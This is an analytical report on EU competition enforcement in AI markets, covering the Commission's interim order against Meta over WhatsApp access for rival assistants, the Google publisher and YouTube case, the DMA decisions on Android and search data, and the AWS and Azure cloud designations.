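Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main law on antitrust procedure, allows interim measures if the Commission can show that a company's conduct appears "at first sight" to break competition law and that there is an urgent need to act because competition could otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. The Commission does not have to prove the infringement to the standard of a final decision, but the test is still demanding. Before the Meta decision, the Commission had ordered interim measures under this regulation only once, against Broadcom. The Commission published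 the full Meta decision in October 2026.

The Commission found that Meta had apparently held a dominant position in consumer messaging across the EEA, through WhatsApp, since at least January 2023. *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the American law firm Steptoe, explains that the finding rests on WhatsApp's many European users and on network effects, because people find it hard to leave an app that all their contacts use.

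The harder question was whether the ban was an abuse, because even a dominant company may usually choose whom it deals with. In the leading case, Bronner (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that refusing such access is abusive only under strict conditions, including that the network be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. Meta argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, and ChatGPT does reach most of its users through its own app and website. Under Bronner, that argument could have won Meta the case.

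The Commission used a newer test that is easier to meet. The test comes from a February 2025 Court of Justice ruling on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company developed its platform so that others could use it. The Commission reasoned that Meta had built the WhatsApp interface for other companies and kept it open to them for more than three years, and concluded that "access does not need to be indispensable". Schrepel searched 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites the Android Auto judgment.

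He also points out that in older cases, such as one about spare parts for watches, the Commission treated past supply as one factor within the strict test, whereas Meta's past supply helped it decide that the test did not apply. Before the Commission published the decision, Steptoe expected indispensability to be a decisive question in the main investigation. It could still become one if the EU courts find that the Commission interpreted the Android Auto judgment too broadly.

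Meta could not rely on its incentive to invest either. Dominant companies often argue that they will build less if they have to share what they build. The Commission answered that Meta had already decided to invest and to grant access, and that a company that voluntarily opens such a platform cannot raise this argument afterwards. This is convincing against Meta, which built the interface voluntarily. But if the same reasoning applies generally, a company that fears it can never close a platform again, or charge for it, may decide not to open the next one.

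Meta also said that the assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected this as a reason for excluding them. Ribera thought Meta's real purpose was to use WhatsApp's reach to promote Meta AI.

The Commission based its finding of urgency, the second part of the test, on the state of the market. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes a growing market in which small companies and newcomers can still challenge large ones. An assistant that loses access to WhatsApp loses users, and with them the data and revenue it needs to improve. It might have left the market by the time of a final decision, and a fine on Meta would not bring it back. Steptoe notes that the Commission can draw on its Broadcom decision, which established that interim measures can also prevent harm that builds up gradually.

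This argument is strongest for companies such as Luzia, which began on WhatsApp and had less reach elsewhere. It is much weaker for OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, which could survive years without WhatsApp. The Commission also had to predict how the AI market would develop, which has been hard to do. But the test requires only a risk of irreparable harm, and the small assistants faced that risk.

### The order and Meta's appeal

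The order gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free replies. It lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the maximum fines would be about $20 billion, plus $27 million a day.

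Meta publicly objected that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" would get a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach" at the expense of the many European companies that pay (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

Meta has a point about OpenAI, which hardly needs a subsidy. Its point about European businesses is weaker, because they pay Meta mainly for messages they start themselves, such as advertisements and delivery notices, while WhatsApp had made replies to customers free for businesses in general. The order again lets AI assistants reply on the same terms as a shop answering a customer's question. However, an assistant sends far more replies than a shop, and someone has to pay for carrying them.

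Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, did not answer the objection directly. She said that the Commission was only asking Meta "to go back to what they were doing by themselves", with no new engineering. She added that the order would help assistants "large and small", that half of the complainants were American, and that EU rules take no account of nationality. These points indicate that the Commission did not favour European companies, but they do not explain why a company as large as OpenAI should pay nothing. A better answer is that an interim order is meant to preserve the earlier situation, in which assistants paid nothing. To set a fee, the Commission would have had to work out a fair one in a few months.

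Schrepel found no earlier case in which the Commission, acting under Article 102, had ordered a company to give free access, and he notes that the decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. The Commission will probably have to settle that question eventually. If it finally rules against Meta, Meta will want to know whether it may charge a lower fee, and the developers of small assistants will want to know whether they can afford it.

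Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August 2026 (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*), and its law firm, Slaughter and May, has confirmed the appeal. No ruling is known. The order stays in force unless the court grants a separate request to suspend it. A precedent from 2001 should worry the Commission. Under the previous regulation, it ordered IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales, to license its system to competitors. The court suspended that order within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm irreparable, and the Commission later withdrew it. Both doubts could arise again in Meta's case, since the Commission's legal test is new and its argument for irreparable harm depends on a forecast.

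The Commission might have avoided some of this risk by using the DMA, which also allows interim measures and already covers WhatsApp. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* suggests that the Commission may have chosen antitrust law because the case was serious and urgent. Steptoe's simpler explanation is that interim measures under the DMA require an apparent breach of one of its listed duties, and none of them fits this case. The DMA requires WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services, but not to admit AI assistants to its business interface.

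The Commission issued the order almost eight months after Meta changed its policy, and for nearly five of those months the existing assistants faced either a ban or a fee they could not afford. That is slow for an emergency measure. According to MLex's *Italy, Brazil’s speedy WhatsApp interventions highlight limits of EU rules*, a senior enforcer said that the quicker action in Italy and Brazil showed how far EU law limits the Commission's speed. It is still fast compared with ordinary antitrust cases. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* cites a study for DG COMP which found that infringement investigations last almost four years on average. At that pace the Meta investigation would end in late 2029, a few months after the order expires, although the Commission can renew it. Ribera hopes to decide the case sooner.

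### Google's use of publishers' work and YouTube videos

The Commission opened its case against Google on 9 December 2025, five days after its case against Meta. The Meta case is about Meta keeping competitors out of WhatsApp, while the Google case is partly about how a dominant company treats its suppliers. The 2024 policy brief did not include that kind of abuse in its theories of harm.

The first part concerns web publishers. Google shows AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, above the ordinary search results, and offers AI Mode, a tab that answers questions like a chatbot. Both draw on publishers' articles. According to its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the European Commission suspects that Google does not pay publishers appropriately for this and that publishers who refuse would lose their place in Google Search. Many depend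 on Search for their readers, so in practice they cannot refuse. This is a theory of unfair terms in which the publishers are the victims.

The second part concerns YouTube, which Google owns. Anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for purposes that include training AI models, and Google does not pay for that use. The Commission again suspects that these terms are unfair. It also suspects that Google is excluding rivals, because YouTube's rules forbid other AI developers to train on its videos, giving Google a vast supply of training material that its competitors may not use.

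The remedies for the two YouTube theories could conflict. If the Commission ordered Google to open YouTube to other developers, competition between models might improve, but more companies would train on creators' videos without paying them. If it ordered Google to ask creators for consent and pay them, creators would benefit, but rivals would still lack access unless they could obtain licences too. A remedy that served both groups would need to let creators license their videos to any developer, including Google, which would be a much larger change than restoring an old set of terms.

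Google said that the investigation risked stifling innovation in a market more competitive than ever. Google's existing Google-Extended setting lets publishers keep their pages out of the training of its Gemini models, but does not cover AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of Search. Publishers can keep their text out of the overviews by blocking excerpts, but this also removes excerpts from their ordinary search results, which are then likely to attract fewer readers. In January 2026, while the British competition authority was consulting on whether to require a proper opt-out, Google said it was exploring a separate control for the AI features in Search.

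A separate control would address the complaint that publishers cannot refuse, but it would do less about payment. If one newspaper opts out, Google can summarise the same news from another, so the newspaper loses its place in the overview without gaining bargaining power. Publishers would have more power if most of them opted out together, but competition law restricts how far they can coordinate. The Commission would therefore have to decide what the content is worth, which is difficult because publishers have long let Google copy their pages free of charge in exchange for readers. It would have to show that AI summaries have changed this exchange so much that the terms are now unfair, which will depend on evidence of how many readers the summaries divert.

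In summer 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, and in October French publishers filed a complaint. The French competition authority had already fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking promises about how it would negotiate with publishers. One of the breaches was that Google had trained its chatbot on their work without telling them. Because the Commission has opened its own proceedings, national authorities can no longer apply EU competition rules to the same practices, so the outcome for French publishers under those rules now depends mainly on the Commission.

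The Commission is treating the Google case as a priority, but it has no legal deadline and is not known to have sent a statement of objections. It has not imposed interim measures either, which a group of independent publishers requested in July 2025 when it complained about AI Overviews. Publishers that lose readers every month could argue that their harm is as urgent as Luzia's in the WhatsApp case, but interim measures would be harder to design for Google. The Commission could tell Meta to restore its old terms, whereas Google had never offered publishers a separate choice about AI Overviews or a price for the use of their content. The Commission would therefore have to design those terms itself before finishing its investigation.

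## Digital Markets Act decisions on Android, search data and cloud, 2026

In July 2026 the Commission used the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to tell Google in detail how to open Android phones and its search data to rival AI services. A gatekeeper must obey the DMA's fixed duties even if nobody has shown that its conduct harms competition. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove dominance, and the company cannot excuse itself by showing that customers benefit. A gatekeeper therefore has less to dispute under the DMA than in an abuse-of-dominance case, where Meta can argue for years about whether it was dominant and whether its ban on rival assistants was an abuse.

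Only the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, though national authorities can help it investigate. DG COMP and the Commission's digital policy department jointly issued the draft measures for Android in *Commission seeks feedback on measures to ensure interoperability with Google's Android* (European Commission, 2026).

### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The DMA covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, messaging apps and cloud computing. Under Article 3, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper for one of these services if it meets two sets of figures:

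- **The company** has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It also offers the service in at least three member states.
- **The service** has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

A company can rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds if a market investigation shows that its service is an important gateway. In February 2024 the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's search engine Bing were not important gateways despite their size. Two months later it designated Apple's iPad operating system, which had too few end users but eleven times the required number of business users.

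Google easily met the size thresholds for gatekeepers. The Commission designated eight Google services in September 2023, including Google Search and Android, and Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024. When a gatekeeper's compliance falls short, the Commission can open a non-compliance case, which may end in a fine, or adopt a specification decision, which spells out what the gatekeeper must do. It opened specification proceedings on Android and search data on 27 January 2026 and adopted both decisions on 16 July, within the six-month legal limit. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) stresses that such proceedings do not assess whether Google broke the law and carry no fine. But the measures are binding, and the Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring them.

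Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economic think tank, supported the Android proceedings while the measures were still in draft and values the DMA for acting faster than antitrust cases. The proceedings took only six months, but Google's duties had already applied for more than two years by the time the Commission spelled them out, and Android users will not notice a difference until the summer of 2027.

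### Rival assistants on Android

Google's assistant, Gemini, can read what is on an Android screen, act inside other apps and wake when its user speaks. An assistant that users install themselves can do little of this. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, so a rival developer is at a disadvantage on most of the phones it could reach. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Google to give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. The decision applies this to 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups.

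| Group | What a rival assistant must be able to do | What Google may reserve for certified assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Open when the user holds down the home button; respond to its own wake word, even with the screen off | Nothing |
| Context | Search the data that apps store on the phone; use the screen and sensors to make suggestions unprompted; receive live sound and images | Stored app data and unprompted suggestions |
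| Actions | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message; operate apps in a hidden window as a person would; change the phone's settings | All three |
| Resources | Use the AI models that come with Android; install and run its own; keep working in the background | Nothing |

Users must consent, and apps decide which of their data and tasks to open to assistants. Google must also provide the access on other manufacturers' Android phones, and it may not require an assistant to be the phone's default. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time. Without this rule, Google could comply with the list and still stay ahead by adding new functions only for its own services.

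Google must implement most of the measures with Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, so that a user could call one for cooking and another for work.

The five features in the right-hand column could be misused. An assistant that can operate other apps could order groceries, but a malicious one could empty a bank account. The decision therefore allows Google to set objective privacy and security conditions for these features. Independent bodies, as well as Google, will certify assistants. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

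The April draft had no such scheme, and Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that it hands back control that the draft had taken away. The restricted features are the ones a rival most needs in order to match Gemini. Some conditions are also hard to test, such as that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google approves the outside certifiers and can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. (The analysis counts twelve features where the Commission counts 11, because it treats integration with Google's own apps separately.)

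The analysis also finds the scheme hard to reconcile with a March 2025 decision in which the Commission told Apple how to open the iPhone to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. The Commission wrote in that decision that access "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". The risks differ, since headphones cannot read and answer a user's email. That justifies a security check but does not explain why Google should have so large a part in checking its own competitors. The four-week limit gives rivals some protection against delay, but they have less protection against vague criteria. Outsiders will also find abuses harder to spot because Google no longer has to publish most of its progress reports, which the draft had required.

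Google had objected to both proceedings from the start. In January 2026 it said that Android was open by design and that further rules, often driven by competitors' complaints, would compromise privacy, security and innovation. In May, Apple (2026) criticized the draft in more detail, warning that voice activation could record people by accident, that assistants would gain access to too much data, and that the measures conflicted with EU cybersecurity law. Apple has its own interest in the outcome, because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone and the Commission could order similar measures there. Certification addresses part of Apple's complaint about data and app access, but every assistant may use wake words without being certified.

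### What Google must share from Search

Search engines improve by recording what people search for and which results they click. Google has over 90% of the European market, so it collects far more of this data than any other search engine. The same data helps AI chatbots, which often look up web pages before answering. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to share ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines on fair terms, after anonymising users' personal data.

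Google has offered a search dataset since March 2024, but PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, which draws on the Commission's published reasoning, reports that only one company licensed it, and that company acquired only a small sample. A full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million and was on average four and a half months old. The bigger problem was the privacy rule, under which Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Because people word their searches in many different ways, this rule and a second threshold removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries. The remaining data mostly covered common searches, where small search engines need the least help.

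The July decision requires Google to check the parts of a query instead of the whole query. Google must remove queries that contain rare terms, such as passwords or most people's full names, and queries that are unusually long. A search for "vegan bakery near Ghent station open Sunday" could stay in the data even if only one person had ever typed it, because every word in it is common. Google must also delete account names and exact times. It may give a user's location, device type and language only in combinations that at least 1,000 users share, up from 50 in the April draft, a technique called k-anonymity. Google may link at most three related searches by the same person, which makes it harder to piece together details of someone's life from a long series of searches.

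Google argued that this was not anonymisation. In its view, EU data protection law requires that nobody can realistically be identified once the data leaves Google, and a contract with the recipient cannot make up for weak technical protection. It told Politico in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules. The Commission replied that technical measures, contracts and audits together make the risk of identification insignificant. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, may not combine it with other data and must pass an independent audit before they receive any. The Commission also reads Article 6(11) as protecting the person who searches, not everyone whose name appears in a search.

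Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* finds the final safeguards much better than the draft's but doubts that they meet the ordinary data protection standard. A query made entirely of common words can still be unique, and someone with other information could recognise its author. This weakness is hard to remove because the new dataset's greater usefulness over the old one also comes from unusual combinations of common words.

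The Commission's reasoning also describes how Google tried to influence the public consultation. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties, at least 30 of which then made submissions or contacted the Commission. It confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The number of critical replies is therefore poor evidence of how widely people shared Google's concerns. Google's two-hour test deserves more attention, and independent researchers could settle the matter by attacking the final version of the dataset. The Commission has kept the option of changing the measures if such an attack succeeds.

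### The price, and which chatbots qualify

The price will reflect what it costs Google to prepare and deliver the data, plus a limited return on the capital involved. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value. Each recipient can receive the data for up to five years, in daily batches at least seven days old. Recipients may use it to interpret queries, rank pages and decide which sites to index, but not to train general-purpose AI models, build advertising profiles or systematically copy Google's results, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data.

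Wolters Kluwer points out that the low price gives Google more reason to delay sharing the data or to degrade it, because Google will earn so little from it. A patent owner who must license on fair terms, by contrast, is tempted to charge too much. The decision sets a series of deadlines, with a final price due in January 2027, when sharing must begin, but it provides no temporary access if a dispute over the price drags on.

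Google said that AI chatbots were virtual assistants and had no right to the data. The Commission looked at how they work. A chatbot with web search has a language model that writes the answer and a separate component that finds pages, and the Commission concluded that this component does the same job as a traditional search engine. A chatbot therefore qualifies if it can search the web in general, even when search is only part of a larger product. The company behind it must also meet these conditions:

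- It has offered search in the EU for at least two years, or is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
- Its search service has had at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU over the past year.
- It is not under EU sanctions, and no country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk controls it.
- It processes the data in the European Economic Area, or somewhere with equivalent protection.

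Read literally, the first condition excludes an established AI company that added web search less than two years ago, because such a company meets neither half of it. Anthropic, founded in 2021, brought web search to European users of its chatbot Claude in 2025, so it may have to wait until 2027 to apply, while a well-funded newcomer could apply at once. The condition also excludes good small developers that have not raised enough money, as Wolters Kluwer notes.

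The shared data will include searches in AI Overviews and the first query of each session in AI Mode, the two Google features at issue in the Commission's antitrust case on publishers' content. The Commission considers Gemini another way into Google Search, but left the sharing of Gemini's data to later talks. The more people ask Gemini instead of using the search page, the less rivals will learn from the dataset about what people want to know.

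If chatbots are treated as search engines, their developers could eventually face duties too. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the DMA's threshold for end users. If it meets the other thresholds for three years, the Commission could designate it a gatekeeper on the same reasoning that entitles it to Google's data.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

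AI developers need data centres before they can serve users, but the Commission has moved more slowly on cloud computing. On 18 November 2025 it opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, under the DMA. A third investigation is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. The Dutch competition authority is helping with all three.

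Amazon and Microsoft are easily large enough as companies, but their cloud services do not meet the DMA's user thresholds. The DMA was written with consumer platforms in mind. Its annex counts only those who pay to use a cloud service as its end users, so if a video service with 45 million European viewers runs on AWS, those viewers do not count as AWS's users. Hardly any business supplier could reach 45 million paying users, even if much of the economy depended on it.

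The Commission therefore relied on the qualitative route. On 25 June 2026, it took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure are both important gateways between businesses and their customers. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their turnover, the cost to customers of switching, and their investment, which seems to have far outpaced competitors'. It also says that AI tools and partnerships "have become a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Demand for AI is bringing new business to cloud companies, and the Commission thinks that AWS and Azure keep a large share of it within their own ecosystems.

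The Commission could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under the merger rules, but under the Digital Markets Act it can treat the partnership as one reason why customers choose Azure and stay there. That argument became weaker in April 2026, when Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's models ended. Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested heavily, sells its models through Microsoft's and Google's clouds as well as Amazon's. Customers who want a particular model now have more choice of cloud, so the Commission will need to show that something else keeps them from switching, such as the cost of moving their data or the tools they have built around the model.

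The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, objects that the Commission has only asserted that AI will entrench the two companies. It notes that the British competition authority examined the same companies on fuller evidence and settled for voluntary commitments. It also argues, as AWS does, that the EU already has a law on switching between clouds, the Data Act, which will ban switching charges from January 2027. But the Act applies to all cloud providers alike, and removing a fee does not help a customer whose software only works on Azure.

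Microsoft complained that the Commission had paid too little attention to Google Cloud and Gemini, according to Digital Pakistan. The complaint has some merit, because Google is the only large cloud company that also has its own leading AI model. But Google's cloud is smaller, and the Commission has to show that a company's position is already entrenched. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, welcomed the preliminary view in its statement *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* and accused both companies of locking in customers and shutting out competitors.

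Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the Commission was preparing to adopt the designations in November 2026, but that the date could slip. No final decision was public by early December. Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply.

Even then, the benefit to AI developers might be limited. Article 6(7), on which the Android decision rests, applies only to operating systems and virtual assistants. Other duties would help customers move their data, but none clearly requires a cloud company to sell scarce computing capacity to a developer that competes with it. The withholding of such capacity was the first danger DG COMP listed in 2024. This gap makes the third investigation important, because the Commission can update existing duties without a new law.

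Adding AI to the DMA as a separate category of service would require legislation, but the July decisions did not depend on such a change. The DMA required the Commission to review the whole law by 3 May 2026, and the Commission's 2025 consultation for that review included questions on AI.

### Apple Intelligence and the cost of delay

Opponents of the DMA say it keeps new products from Europeans. Their best-known example is Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that summarise messages, rewrite text and create images. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not bring them to the EU that year, because the DMA's interoperability rules could force it to weaken its products' privacy and security. The Commission answered that gatekeepers were welcome to offer their services in Europe if they followed the rules. Vestager called the announcement a striking admission that Apple preferred to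 launch AI where it did not have to allow competition.

The features reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones at the end of March 2025. Europeans with a Mac could use them in American English from October, and the DMA does not cover the Mac's operating system. This supports Apple's claim that the iPhone delay was related to the law. But the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions were not released anywhere until March, so many Europeans would have had to wait until then anyway to use the features in their own language. The DMA caused little or no delay for them, and a delay of about five months for those content with English.

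Other features took longer. Apple held back live translation through its AirPods in Europe until December 2025, when Europeans still could not control their iPhones from a Mac, a feature Americans had had for more than a year. The Commission maintains that nothing in the DMA requires a company to lower its privacy or security standards, and the law did not forbid any of these launches. But Apple was right to expect that it might have to share what it built. The Commission imposed that duty on Google's AI features in July 2026, and Google now faces a similar choice with each new AI function. It can give the function to rival assistants on the same day as Gemini or leave it out of European phones.
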